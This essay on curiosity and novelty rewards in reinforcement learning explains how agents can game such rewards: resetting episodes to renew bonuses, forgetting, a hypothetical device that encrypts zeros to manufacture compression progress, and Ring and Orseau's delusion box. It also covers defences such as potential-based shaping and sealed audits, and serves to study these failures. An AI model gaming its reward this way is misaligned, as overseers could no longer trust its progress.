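A *lifetime bonus* keeps its record across episodes. With the usual $1/\sqrt{N}$, each room gives a bonus of only 0.1 by the hundredth tour, so the tour yields 0.09 per step. That is still more than the 0.025 per step from walking to the eleventh room, which gives a bonus of 1 for 40 extra steps. An agent that compares these rates would stop touring only after about 1,320 tours. With a bonus of $1/N$, which some researchers have used instead, it would leave on the 37th. An agent with a lifetime bonus can therefore waste a lot of time on old rooms, but it eventually leaves them for new ones, which it never does with the episodic bonus.

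An erased record can also mislead an agent that never ends an episode on purpose. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (Parisi, Dean and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four states. The agent always starts in A and can go to B or D. From B it can move back and forth between B and C, but once it enters D it stays there. With a bonus of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of visits to a state, and six moves, the route through B and C earns $1+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac13 \approx 3.67$, and the route to D earns $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\tfrac15+\tfrac16 = 2.45$. The counts return to zero before each new episode, so the route through B and C always earns more, and the best policy never visits D.

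Parisi and colleagues wanted to train agents on intrinsic reward alone, so they could not keep the counts forever. The bonuses would shrink towards zero, and once all rewards are zero, every policy is as good as any other. They therefore erase the counts at random, with a probability of at most $1-\gamma$ at each step. If $\gamma = 0.99$, this happens at most once every 100 steps on average. A new episode can then begin with the old counts still in place, and the agent gets more reward by going to D. In the ten-room building, random erasure would also remove the incentive to reset, because ending the episode would no longer erase the counts. The old rooms would still give bonuses again whenever the counts were erased.

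### When ending the episode is worthwhile

The loop in the ten-room building also requires the agent's return to count rewards that come after the reset. Suppose the agent has just visited the tenth room, and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the return stops at the end of the episode, the agent walks on to the eleventh room, because that room is worth $0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$ and resetting now is worth nothing. If the return continues into later episodes, the agent resets, because resetting now and touring forever is worth about 90, while visiting the eleventh room first and then doing the same is worth about 61.

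There are good reasons to let the return continue after the game ends. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), which introduced RND, gives the example of a player called Alice who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. She will probably fail and lose the game. If her return stops there, failing means losing all future reward, and she may become too cautious to try. In reality she loses less, because she only has to play through the familiar opening again.

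In Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms, agents that received only the RND bonus found more rooms when their return included bonuses from later games. One run reached 21 rooms. When the agents also received game points, including later bonuses still led them to more rooms, but their average score stayed about the same.

For game points, though, the RND paper warns of the same loop as in the ten-room building. An agent could find a reward near the start, lose the game deliberately, collect the reward again, and repeat this endlessly. Burda and colleagues therefore estimated the return from novelty separately from the return from points, and only the novelty return continues past the end of a game. RND's predictor keeps what it has learned from one game to the next, so its reward works like a lifetime bonus that restarting should not renew.

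No researcher appears to have documented an agent that ends episodes to regain novelty. The restart loop in the RND paper is hypothetical, and the agent in it restarts to collect points rather than novelty. In one episode shown in the paper, the RND bonus rose sharply several times when the agent lost a life, but this doesn't show that the agent died on purpose to get the bonus. Resetting for novelty may be rare because the loop can arise only when the bonus is episodic, the return continues after the reset and the agent can cause the reset.

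### Why designers erase the record anyway

A lifetime bonus for exploring a place can run out too early. *Deep Curiosity Search* (Stanton and Clune, 2018) describes a hallway that ends in a locked door, with the key somewhere else. If the agent explores the hallway at length before it finds the key, the bonus there is gone, and the agent may never go back to open the door. An episodic bonus returns in each new game, so the agent keeps visiting places in different orders and may discover that it is better to fetch the key first.

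In one experiment, researchers divided the screens of Atari games into square tiles and gave the agent a bonus of 1 for each tile it touched for the first time in a game. The program cleared its record of touched tiles only when the agent had lost all its lives, so the agent could not collect bonuses for old tiles again by losing a single life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the median score over 25 runs was 3,500 points. Without the bonus, the same learning algorithm failed to find even the first key in all but a handful of episodes. In Seaquest, which requires little exploration, the bonus nearly doubled the median score from 1,791 to 3,443.

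The method has drawbacks, as Stanton and Clune acknowledge. In a maze, it rewards the agent for exploring every dead end in every episode. It also did badly in some games, such as Private Eye, where it scored a median of 1,105 points. An earlier method that kept a lifetime record scored 15,806, although the two methods differed in other ways too.

### A new level after every reset

Some programs generate a new level for each episode, with the rooms, doors and goal in different places. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, point out that an agent is unlikely to see any state twice in these environments, and show that earlier intrinsic rewards work poorly there. If a lifetime bonus is based on whole states, nearly every state counts as new. If it is based on something coarser, such as the agent's coordinates, the top-left corner of a new map counts as familiar because the agent has visited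 that corner in other maps. RIDE instead rewards actions that greatly change the agent's learned features of the state, and divides this reward by the square root of the number of visits to the state within the episode.

*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared global bonuses, episodic bonuses and their product in MiniHack, a collection of small dungeon games. In one game, the agent had to cross several rooms with lava walls, and touching the lava ended the episode. The researchers varied the number of maps and whether the bonus counted the agent's position or the game's text messages (such as "The door opens!"). The table gives the average reward over five runs. Without any bonus, the agents earned close to zero.

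| Game | Number of maps | What the bonus counts | Lifetime | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava rooms | 1 | Positions | 0.99 | 0.83 | |
| Lava rooms | 3 | Positions | 0.59 | 0.92 | |
| Lava rooms | 5 | Positions | 0.23 | 0.98 | |
| Lava rooms | 10 | Positions | 0.02 | 0.78 | |
| Lava rooms | New map every episode | Positions | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Lava rooms | New map every episode | Messages | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
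| Room with a locked door | New map every episode | Messages | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Corridors with dead ends | 1 | Positions | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

Henaff and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much the maps have in common. A lifetime bonus sends the agent to one kind of place after another as the bonus in each runs out. This works if the valuable places are the same on every map. When the goal moves, the agent may have already used up the bonus at the next map's goal position. Messages don't have this problem, because a message about an opened door signals progress on any map.

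An episodic bonus rewards the agent for covering everything within one episode, which can be impossible. If each of $M$ corridors takes a whole episode to cross, the agent gets the same episodic bonus in all of them and has a 1 in $M$ chance of settling on the one with the reward. In the corridor game, results with the episodic bonus varied widely between runs (0.10 ± 0.68).

The product gives $1/\sqrt{N}$ for the first visit in an episode and nothing for later visits. In the ten-room building, the $n$-th tour would earn $10/\sqrt{n}$, so the reward for old rooms shrinks even though the program keeps clearing the episodic record. Adding the two bonuses would not help, because a tour would always earn more than 10. Henaff and colleagues found a similar difference on 16 MiniHack tasks when they combined RND with E3B, an episodic bonus for states too varied to count. Multiplying the two clearly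 raised the median score, but adding them did not. They attribute this to the lifetime part shrinking during training while the episodic part does not, so the episodic part eventually dominates the sum.

The product was a compromise on harder tasks. It nearly matched RND in Montezuma's Revenge, where every episode is the same. In Habitat, a realistic simulator of home interiors, it did better than lifetime bonuses but worse than E3B alone.

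The surprise from new levels can also be empty. The agent can learn rules that hold on every map, such as that keys open doors, and it can learn what kinds of maps the program tends to produce. Once it has learned both, the layout of the next map is as unpredictable as the next picture on a noisy TV. An agent that restarted just to see new layouts would be surprised every time without getting better at predicting the next one. An agent that stays and explores learns the current layout, but that knowledge is useful only until the episode ends.

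### A bonus for visits, and a memory of them

The record used to calculate a novelty bonus is separate from the memory an agent uses to choose its actions. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested how the two work together. They paired each of six neural networks, five with memory and one without, with each of two bonuses, E3B and NovelD. NovelD rewards moves towards more novel states the first time the agent visits them in an episode. They ran each combination ten times.

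One task was a grid with an invisible path. A step off the path sent the agent back to the beginning, but the path stayed the same, so the agent had to remember where it had gone wrong. The program cleared E3B's record only between episodes. Without a bonus, the networks with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of trials. E3B raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate from 17% to 63% and RetNet's from 16% to 56%. The older GRU and LSTM networks gained only three or four percentage points. The network without memory fell from 6% to almost zero because it earned the bonus for visiting new squares but could not use what it had found there.

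In another task, the agent had to look for an object near the start and remember it until reaching a distant junction. Without a bonus, GRU, LSTM and RetNet performed at chance, and E3B raised their success rates by 42 to 48 percentage points. In a third task, the program showed the agent a sequence of symbols to repeat backwards, so there was nothing to explore, and neither bonus made a substantial difference.

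An episodic bonus can also distract an agent from a helpful reward. When the researchers rewarded each step forward along the invisible path, RetNet reached 75% without a bonus and only 61% with E3B. Three of the other four networks with memory also did worse with E3B. But bonuses can help when the reward discourages the agent. When the researchers gave a small penalty for each step off the path, all six networks failed completely without a bonus, and either bonus restored most of the performance of the networks with memory.

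### When the model forgets

Neural networks often lose old knowledge when they learn something new, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. For a curious agent, this works like an unintended reset. The model's error on an old scene rises again, so the agent gets reward for returning to it.

In *Never Forget*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module in ViZDoom. After about 10 million steps, the agents' performance dropped sharply and their curiosity reward suddenly increased. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents had forgotten their earlier exploration and treated familiar states as new. The timing fits this account, but it would also fit if the policy had failed first and taken the agents to places the model predicted less well. When Yang and colleagues replaced the prediction of the next state with an estimate of *optical flow*, the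 movement of image parts between two frames, they saw no such drop.

*Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (Hwang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence by measuring the reward for a single unchanging screen. Every episode of the Atari game Jamesbond starts with the same image. The RND reward for this image should fall as the agent sees it repeatedly, but it rose during training.

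They looked for the cause in a 10 by 10 grid, with each square represented by a fixed list of random numbers. An agent moved at random from the centre and could not step back onto its starting square. With episodes of 200 steps, RND's error on the starting square kept falling. When the episodes gradually became longer, the error rose, as it did when the agent never returned to the start. Longer episodes mean more training on other squares between visits to the starting square. In Jamesbond, an agent survives longer as it gets better at the game, so improving can make it forget the beginning.

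This weakens the protection that Burda and colleagues relied on when they let the return continue past death, because the start of the game earns little reward only while the model can still predict it. Hwang and colleagues also recorded scenes in which a Jamesbond agent was about to die and measured their RND reward at three points in training. The reward fell between 20 million and 60 million frames but had risen again by 100 million. They say such a reward misguides the agent towards death. They suggest that the agent had begun to reach the ocean more often, where the background and enemies are different, and that training on these images displaced what the model had learned from the older ones. The measurement shows a renewed incentive to visit those scenes, but not that the agent died in order to see them.

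Hwang and colleagues tested the effect of forgetting in a six-room MiniGrid task. The agent received a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is a state's visit count, and every count was multiplied by a constant slightly below 1 at each update. Without this decay, the agent's average reward reached 0.6 within 10 million steps. It did worse with a factor of 0.9995 and got almost no reward with 0.999. They describe the latter as only 0.1% forgetting, but the loss compounds. At a factor of 0.999, a state that isn't revisited loses half its count in about 700 updates, and a count of 100 falls to 1 in about 4,600, which restores the bonus to its first-visit value.

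The proposed remedy, FARCuriosity, keeps several small curiosity models instead of one. When the surprise in a place is unusually high, the agent stores the current model together with the observation and starts a new one. When a later observation resembles a stored one, the agent brings back the old model. This keeps later training in other places from overwriting what a model has learned. FARCuriosity forgot less than plain RND and scored better in Atari games with highly varied scenes.

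### Subtracting losses from gains

Suppose an agent's knowledge, on some scale, rises from 0 to 10, falls back to 0, and rises to 10 again. If the reward counts only gains, the agent receives a total of 20, although its knowledge ends at 10. If the reward also subtracts the loss, the total is $10 - 10 + 10 = 10$, which is the net change. The agent then can't get more than 10 by repeatedly losing and regaining the same knowledge.

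The rule needs a small correction for agents that discount the future. If an agent gains 10 now and loses it 100 steps later, the loss counts only $0.99^{100} \times 10 \approx 3.7$ in its return, so the cycle is still profitable. The correction is to multiply the new level of knowledge by $\gamma$. With $\Phi_t$ for the agent's knowledge after step $t$, the reward is

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}.$$

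While knowledge stays at 10, this charges the agent 0.1 per step, which exactly offsets the advantage of postponing the loss. When the discounted rewards are added up, all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} F_t = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi_T - \Phi_0$$

The total depends only on where the agent's knowledge starts and where it ends. Rewards of this form are called *potential-based*, and $\Phi$ is the *potential*. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such rewards leave a task's best policies unchanged when the potential depends only on the environment's state. Malegaonkar and colleagues note that neither E3B nor NovelD has this form, so both can change which policy is best.

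In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) extended the result to potentials that depend on the agent's entire history, including what it has learned. They proved that a reward built from such a potential does not change which learning algorithm is best on average over a given range of environments. For an agent that learns an ordinary policy in a single environment, they proved a similar guarantee if the potential is bounded and never falls. In an environment with finitely many states, one such potential is the number of different states the agent has ever visited. This number must eventually stop growing, after which the reward is the same at every step whatever the agent does. They applied this approach to a curiosity reward to counter the noisy TV.

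*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts arbitrary intrinsic rewards into a potential-based form for environments with episodes. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the potential in this method is the intrinsic reward that the agent can expect to collect in future under its current policy. The final potential $\Phi_T$ must be the same for every ending, for instance zero, because otherwise an agent whose episode ends at a high potential keeps the reward it received as the potential rose. In the ten-room building, if the potential is the number of rooms visited in the episode and we ignore discounting, a tour adds 10 to the agent's reward and the reset subtracts 10, so repeating the tour gains the agent nothing.

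The rule prevents an agent from being rewarded twice for the same knowledge, but someone still has to define $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ counts distinct observations, watching static keeps raising it. If $\Phi$ measures the agent's confidence, the agent can raise it by becoming more certain of something false.

Forgetting causes a different problem because it usually happens while the agent is somewhere else. An agent that is learning about the ocean in Jamesbond makes no predictions about the opening screen, so its errors there go unmeasured. A learning-progress reward that compares errors just before and after an update can miss the forgetting and then give full reward for the relearning. To subtract the forgetting from its reward, the agent would have to keep testing itself on old observations, which takes storage and computation. An agent able to tamper with its own memory could also erase the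 evidence that it had ever known more. Knowledge that can be forgotten also violates the condition, in the second proof by Lidayan and colleagues, that the potential never falls.

With generated levels, the designer also has to decide which knowledge $\Phi$ measures. If it measures knowledge of the current level, $\Phi$ falls at every new level, and an agent that can choose when to move on may stay in a level it has already mastered. If $\Phi$ counts everything learned about any level, it keeps rising as the agent learns layouts it will never see again. Measuring only what carries over from one level to the next would avoid both problems, but the agent would need to know in advance which of its discoveries will carry over.

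## Can an agent manufacture its own discoveries?

In theory, an agent that earns reward for finding patterns can manufacture its own discoveries by building a device that hides a simple pattern and later reveals it. The best-known case concerns *compression progress*, a later version of Jürgen Schmidhuber's learning progress. Here the agent earns reward for every bit it saves by finding a shorter description of its stored data.

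### Reward for a shorter description

A suitable code can store an observation in about as many bits as its surprisal, so a model that predicts data well can also be used to compress it well.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that keeps its entire history $h$ of observations, actions and rewards. A program called the *compressor* can reproduce this history, and a learning algorithm keeps trying to shorten it. If $C(p,h)$ is the number of bits that compressor $p$ needs for the history, the reward for replacing an old compressor with a new one is

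$$r = C(p_{\text{old}},h) - C(p_{\text{new}},h).$$

The agent has to test both compressors on the same history, because otherwise it would lose reward whenever new observations made the history longer. Schmidhuber's example of a discovery that earns a large reward is the law of gravity, a very short piece of code that shortens every record of a falling apple.

Under this rule, an agent gets no reward for watching static, because a million random black and white pixels take a million bits to record however long it studies them. It gets almost no reward in a dark room either. It soon finds that "a million zeros" describes everything its camera has recorded, and after that it can't shorten the description any further. Schmidhuber calls both cases boring and rejects the usual notion of surprise for this reason.

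Schmidhuber extends the idea to people. Data is beautiful to an observer who can describe it in few bits, and interesting while the description is still getting shorter. A listener should choose a song with a pattern they can quickly learn, rather than one they have just heard ten times in a row or one so strange that it sounds like noise. Scientists look for laws that shorten the record of their experiments, and artists combine familiar things so that the whole has a shorter description than the separate parts. When he was learning to juggle in front of a mirror, Schmidhuber noticed himself grinning whenever he made progress.

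These are illustrations, and he concedes that the evidence about people is anecdotal. He proposes a proper test in which people learn to predict sequences of events and report how rewarding it feels. The feeling should be strongest when their predictions are improving fastest and should disappear when they stop improving.

### A device that hides zeros

In 2009 Schmidhuber spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum*, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI, because it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, replied from the audience that such an AI would instead build objects that generate secret keys, encrypt very regular streams of 1s and 0s with them, and then reveal the keys. He told the story again in a 2016 talk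 at Stanford, transcribed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Alignment*.

Both accounts are Yudkowsky's. Schmidhuber's 2008 paper claims less, since it combines the compression reward with rewards for external tasks and explicitly sets aside the possibility of harmful curiosity. The objection is most serious when compression progress is the agent's only goal.

Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. It uses a *stream cipher*, which expands the key into a million random-looking bits and flips each message bit that lines up with a 1. Since the message is all zeros, the encrypted stream is the same as the expanded key. The agent knows how the cipher works but can't see the key, which the device generated at random.

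To the agent, the stream looks like a million coin flips, so storing it takes a million bits. Then the device reveals the key, which takes another 256 bits to store. The agent can now replace the stream with "a million zeros, encrypted with this key". Even if this description takes several hundred bits, the agent saves over 999,000 bits and earns a reward of that size.

An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would see the same events very differently. If it knew the set-up, it would know that only $2^{256}$ streams are possible, one for each key. Each of the first 256 bits or so would rule out about half the remaining keys. After that it could work out the key and predict the rest of the stream. The most it could learn from the stream and the key together is

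$$H(\text{key}) + H(\text{stream}\mid\text{key}) = 256 + 0 = 256 \text{ bits},$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average surprisal.

| Bits needed | Limited agent | Ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| For the stream, when it arrives | 1,000,000 | about 256 |
| For the key, when it arrives | 256 | about 0 |
| For both, afterwards | about 256 | about 256 |
| Bits saved | about 1,000,000 | about 0 |

The ideal reasoner learns 256 bits about the key but earns no compression reward, because it never needed a long description of the stream. No real agent can do this, since trying every key at $10^{18}$ keys per second would take about $4\times10^{51}$ years. The exploit therefore works only if the reward counts the bits saved by a reasoner with limited computation, which is the kind of reasoner Schmidhuber designed his reward for.

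### Why nothing pays better

We can see why the device is so profitable by adding up the rewards. Suppose each new observation $o_t$ first costs its surprisal $S(o_t)$, and the agent later finds shorter descriptions. Apart from the length of the compressor it started with, its total reward is then

$$\sum_t r_t = \sum_t S(o_t) - C_{\text{final}},$$

the bits the observations cost on arrival minus the bits the whole history costs at the end. The ideal data is as surprising as possible when it arrives and as simple as possible afterwards. If the agent can always store raw data as it comes, a stream of a million bits never costs much more than a million, so no stream of that length can earn much more than the encrypted zeros do. Falling apples earn less per bit. The agent can partly predict them before it knows the law of gravity, and small measurement errors remain after it does.

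The device can then choose a new key and start again. The agent is no better at predicting the second stream than the first, so judged by accuracy, it learned nothing from its surprise. Schmidhuber assumes that an agent which finds a better explanation for its past will also be better at predicting its future, at least in realistic worlds. That assumption fails here because each key explains only the last million bits. He also mentions the digits of $\pi$, which look random to a simple statistical learner although a short program computes them. An agent that recognised a stream as $\pi$ would also save a huge number of bits, but it could then predict every later digit.

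The trick also depends on the agent revisiting stored data. It would earn no reward on average under Learning Progress Monitoring, the remedy for noise that compares errors on new observations, because each new stream is as unpredictable as the last. But a cruder puzzle might work. The agent could display a random picture, look at it until it had memorized it, and then display another.

Yudkowsky argues more generally that science and art came out best only among the options Schmidhuber could think of. An AI searches a larger set, and the highest-scoring option in it may be one no person would have considered, because people tend to look for options they like.

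Nobody appears to have documented a trained agent that built an encryption device, and researchers usually test curious agents in games that offer no way to build one. But agents do learn simpler tricks of this kind. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), agents with an action that renewed their intrinsic reward typically used it more than 45 times per episode, and their average performance fell from 0.829 to 0.136.

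### Can a better reward rule out the device?

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) discusses a nearly identical thought experiment, which Looks credits to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom number generator expands a short *seed* into a long sequence that looks random. The agent stores the sequence, then looks up the seed and replaces the sequence with the seed and the generator's code. The longer the seed and sequence, the larger the reward. The encryption example is the same case, because its message is all zeros and its key serves as the seed.

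Looks points out that most people would find this very boring, which counts against Schmidhuber's claim to explain human curiosity. He adds that people discount future rewards hyperbolically, so that a reward of $r$ after $t$ steps feels worth about $r/(1+t)$. Given a choice between a reward of 4 in ten steps and a reward of 10 in thirteen, a person prefers the 10 (0.71 against 0.36). Ten steps later, the person takes the 4 because it is available immediately and the 10 feels worth only 2.5. Looks suggests that people therefore like art that reveals its patterns gradually and stops them from using up the pleasure too quickly.

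The agent knows the trick because it built the device, but it doesn't know the key. Yudkowsky's version has the device generate the key internally to ensure this. If the agent chose the key itself, the key would already be in its stored history, and a good compressor could use it at once.

The builder could still describe the stream without the key, as "these are the first 256 bits; try every key until one fits, then produce the rest". Looks uses this description to compare different penalties for computing time. If running time is not penalized, the description is about as short as the one with the key, so having the key makes little difference to the length and the objection no longer holds.

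Schmidhuber also offers a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so halving the running time lowers it by one bit. Looks estimates that, under this measure, the gain from learning the seed is at most logarithmic in the seed's length. That estimate fits a sequence so long that writing it out takes about as many steps as trying every seed. For the much shorter million-bit stream, the search needs 256 bits for the start of the stream and about 264 for the time, or about 520 in total. With the key, the total is 256 bits plus about 20 for the time, or about 276. Learning the key would therefore gain about 244 bits, far fewer than a million.

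Both calculations assume that the agent gets credit for a search it could never finish. In Schmidhuber's scheme, the agent evaluates a compressor by running it on the history, so a real agent would have to keep storing the million bits until the key arrived. The key would then let it compress away nearly all of them, whether or not its measure penalized computation time. Looks acknowledges the difficulty, since the theory is meant for agents that are "too resource-constrained to brute-force random seeds". Crediting agents with impossible searches would also remove the reward for many real discoveries, because unlimited search would often have immediately found a pattern that took years to find.

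If the designer instead penalized the agent for effort, the penalty would probably deter science before it deterred making puzzles. A cipher needs only a few operations per bit, while a telescope or a laboratory takes far more effort to build and run.

Looks suggests weighting the data so that an agent earns no reward for compressing pseudorandom sequences but a lot for compressing pictures of faces or the knowledge in books. He admits that this is less elegant. It also requires someone to decide in advance what is worth knowing, and an agent might get around the weights by encrypting a book it already knows. Once the agent has the key, it can turn the apparent noise into a valuable text without learning anything about the contents. Yudkowsky expects this kind of failure in general, because if a designer penalises one bad option, the AI's next-best option will often be a similar one that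 escapes the penalty.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) addresses limited computation more directly. Its measure, *epiplexity*, estimates how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, excluding content that looks random to that observer, such as the output of a pseudorandom generator. The encrypted stream should therefore score close to zero before the key arrives. Once the observer has the key, the structure consists of the key and the cipher, so a reward for the amount of structure would presumably be a few hundred bits per key instead of a million. The agent would gain much less from the device, but it could still collect the smaller reward with each new key.

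Schmidhuber tried a different kind of reward in 1997. Two modules propose computations and bet on the results, and the winner takes reward from the loser. Either module can decline a bet. A module that has learned it can't predict encrypted streams would decline to bet on them, so decrypting one would earn nothing. Under this rule, a discovery earns reward only if it overturns a confident prediction. The weakness is that finding order in what everyone took for noise, such as the digits of $\pi$, may also earn nothing.

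The most complete defence is to score the agent on data it can't influence. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, use a fixed, hidden set of test data, the *sealed audit*. If $\mathcal{E}(\theta_t)$ is the loss on this audit of a model with parameters $\theta_t$, the reward is

$$r_t = \mathcal{E}(\theta_{t-1}) - \mathcal{E}(\theta_t).$$

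As with potential-based rewards, the total depends only on the first and last values, so the agent can't keep collecting reward while its performance on the audit stays the same. The device produces no audit data and a random key doesn't help the model predict any, so the agent gains nothing by building it. Mittal and Gupta show that the guarantee fails if the reward counts only gains and ignores losses, or if it uses the agent's own stream of observations, as Schmidhuber's original reward does.

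This protection limits what the agent can be curious about, because exploring a place the audit doesn't cover earns no reward unless what the agent learns there also helps on the audit. Its total reward also has an upper limit, because the loss can only fall so far. An agent that sees its score repeatedly can also gradually fit its model to the audit. Mittal and Gupta found that such attacks worked on a simple reusable audit, but that rounding the scores or drawing fresh samples kept the damage within a proven limit.

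### Past progress as a guide to future progress

An agent knows its compression progress only after it has done the work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether an agent can tell in advance which data is worth the effort. They have in mind systems that generate their own data or tasks and then learn from them.

They consider the shortest description of a string of data that consists of a model and the details the model leaves out. As the model is allowed to become more complex, the total length stays the same while the extra complexity only memorises details, and it drops when the model captures a real pattern. Suppose the last drop came at complexity $\hat m$ and the agent has now searched up to complexity $t$. The gap $t-\hat m$ is the *stagnation length*. For a string of length $n$, the probability of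 another drop is

$$2^{-(t-\hat m)+O(\log n)}.$$

Each further bit of complexity without progress therefore halves the chance of more progress. The $O(\log n)$ term is an error margin that grows slowly with the string's length, so the formula is uninformative when the stagnation is short. The size and number of earlier drops make little difference.

The result also depends on how the data is assumed to be generated. The formula holds if random typing produces the string itself, and also if random typing produces a program that outputs the string, provided the description is still well above the complexity searched so far. If the description is still 100 bits above that complexity, another drop is about 99 times as likely under the second assumption as under the first, and the expected saving is about 2,475 times as large. If long running times also make a string less probable, the expected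 progress is close to zero.

The proofs involve running times that no physical computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran experiments. They ran every program up to a certain length for up to 100,000 steps on three simple kinds of computer. This came to about 120 million programs on the first, 34 million on the second and 2.3 billion on the third. In all three, the longer it had been since the last progress, the less progress remained on average.

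The theorem doesn't answer the encryption objection because it describes strings from a fixed source. An agent that builds a device chooses its strings, so it can deliberately produce ones with unusual patterns of progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that strings exist for every possible pattern, and that the unusual ones are merely rare.

Their rule would help an agent that came across a long encrypted stream by accident, because the agent would see no progress for a long time and leave before the key appeared. But a device can reveal its keys more often. If it encrypts blocks of 1,000 zeros, each with a new 256-bit key, the agent receives 1,256 bits per block and saves about 1,000 of them. The agent then makes progress in every block, so the rule would rank the device among the most promising things to study.

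Their definition of interest has the same weakness. Under it, the most interesting new object is one that makes the agent's existing data shorter to describe. A 256-bit key that shortens a million stored bits fits that description almost perfectly. The definition could therefore give a system that creates its own data a stronger incentive to build puzzles.

### Would a maximally curious AI find people interesting?

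The objection also matters for a proposal by Elon Musk. When he presented his company xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to preserve humanity because a world with people is much more interesting than one without, just as Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality explicitly, which raises the question of whose morality to use.

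Scott Alexander replied that month in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Most of his objections don't involve self-made surprise, such as the point that scientists are curious about fruit flies and usually harm them. But he also suspected that most formal definitions of curiosity have a "curiosity-superstimulus", something that people would find very boring but that scores higher than anything they care about. His example was an AI that measures interest by complexity and replaces people with random noise.

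Compression progress avoids that example because noise gives no reward, but the encryption device is still a superstimulus for it. Musk's argument compares people with other things that already exist, such as Mars, but an agent that can build things has more options. Much of what people do is either easy to predict or too irregular to compress, so an hour of watching them saves fewer bits than an hour of encrypted zeros at the same data rate. If saved bits were the AI's only goal, it would prefer the encrypted zeros to people. That doesn't show that the AI would harm anyone, but it removes Musk's reason for expecting it to protect them.

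How much self-made surprise undermines Musk's proposal depends on what "curious" means, and he gave no formula for it. If the AI is rewarded for compression progress on its own observations, self-made surprise defeats the proposal. If the reward comes from a sealed audit about the outside world, self-made surprise is a weak objection, but the AI is then interested in people only as far as the audit requires.

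Musk's later descriptions put more weight on truth. In a video clip transcribed in PolitiQuote's *The goal with XAI is to have a maximally truth seeking AI*, he said the purpose was to understand the universe and "what is out there". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Musk had become more confused about alignment and no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. This is a critic's reading of an interview, not a statement by xAI.

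Having an agent seek truth instead of surprise isn't enough to rule out the device. The key inside the box is a fact about the universe, as is the result of every coin flip, and an agent can produce such facts without end. To exclude them, the designers would have to decide which truths are worth knowing, which is the kind of value judgement Musk hoped to avoid programming.

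## Would an agent that seeks knowledge deceive itself?

An ideal agent that seeks knowledge has no reason to feed itself false observations, because it can learn nothing from data it wrote itself. Laurent Orseau, who works on the theory of general artificial intelligence, has defended this idea with several colleagues since 2011. The agents in this theory have unlimited computing power, so the encryption device would not fool them. But they can still mistake noise, a forged memory or a conclusion drawn from their own choice for knowledge.

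The theory builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reinforcement learner. AIXI treats the world as an unknown computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. It starts with every possible program and gives a program $q$ of $|q|$ bits the weight $2^{-|q|}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. After each observation, it discards the programs that would have output something else. If $h$ is the history of actions and observations so far, the remaining weight is

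$$\rho(h)=\sum_{q\text{ consistent with }h}2^{-|q|}.$$

The agent works out every possible future, weights each one by its probability and takes the action with the highest expected *utility*. A utility function gives each history a number, which can stand for reward or anything else. No computer could do these calculations, but the model shows what an agent with unlimited computing power would do.

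### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave agents of this kind a *delusion box*, a hypothetical device that rewrites the agent's observations before the agent receives them. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the world's output and passes the result to the agent. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to be as sure as necessary that the box exists.

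An agent that seeks reward has the box show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it could earn honestly. Using the box earns at least $P$ per step. Ignoring it earns at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if every world without a box pays the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box once

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work pays 0.5, a probability of two thirds is enough.

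A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. If the box can show those observations in three steps, while reaching the goal in the world takes ten, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1%.

A prediction-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 for every correct prediction. In the real world it makes roughly $-\log_2\rho(q)$ errors before it can predict everything, where $\rho(q)$ is the weight of the true program $q$. For a weight of $2^{-100}$, that is about 100 errors. The agent makes fewer errors learning that the box exists, because it doesn't need to understand the rest of the world to do so. It can then make the box show zeros forever and predict every one correctly.

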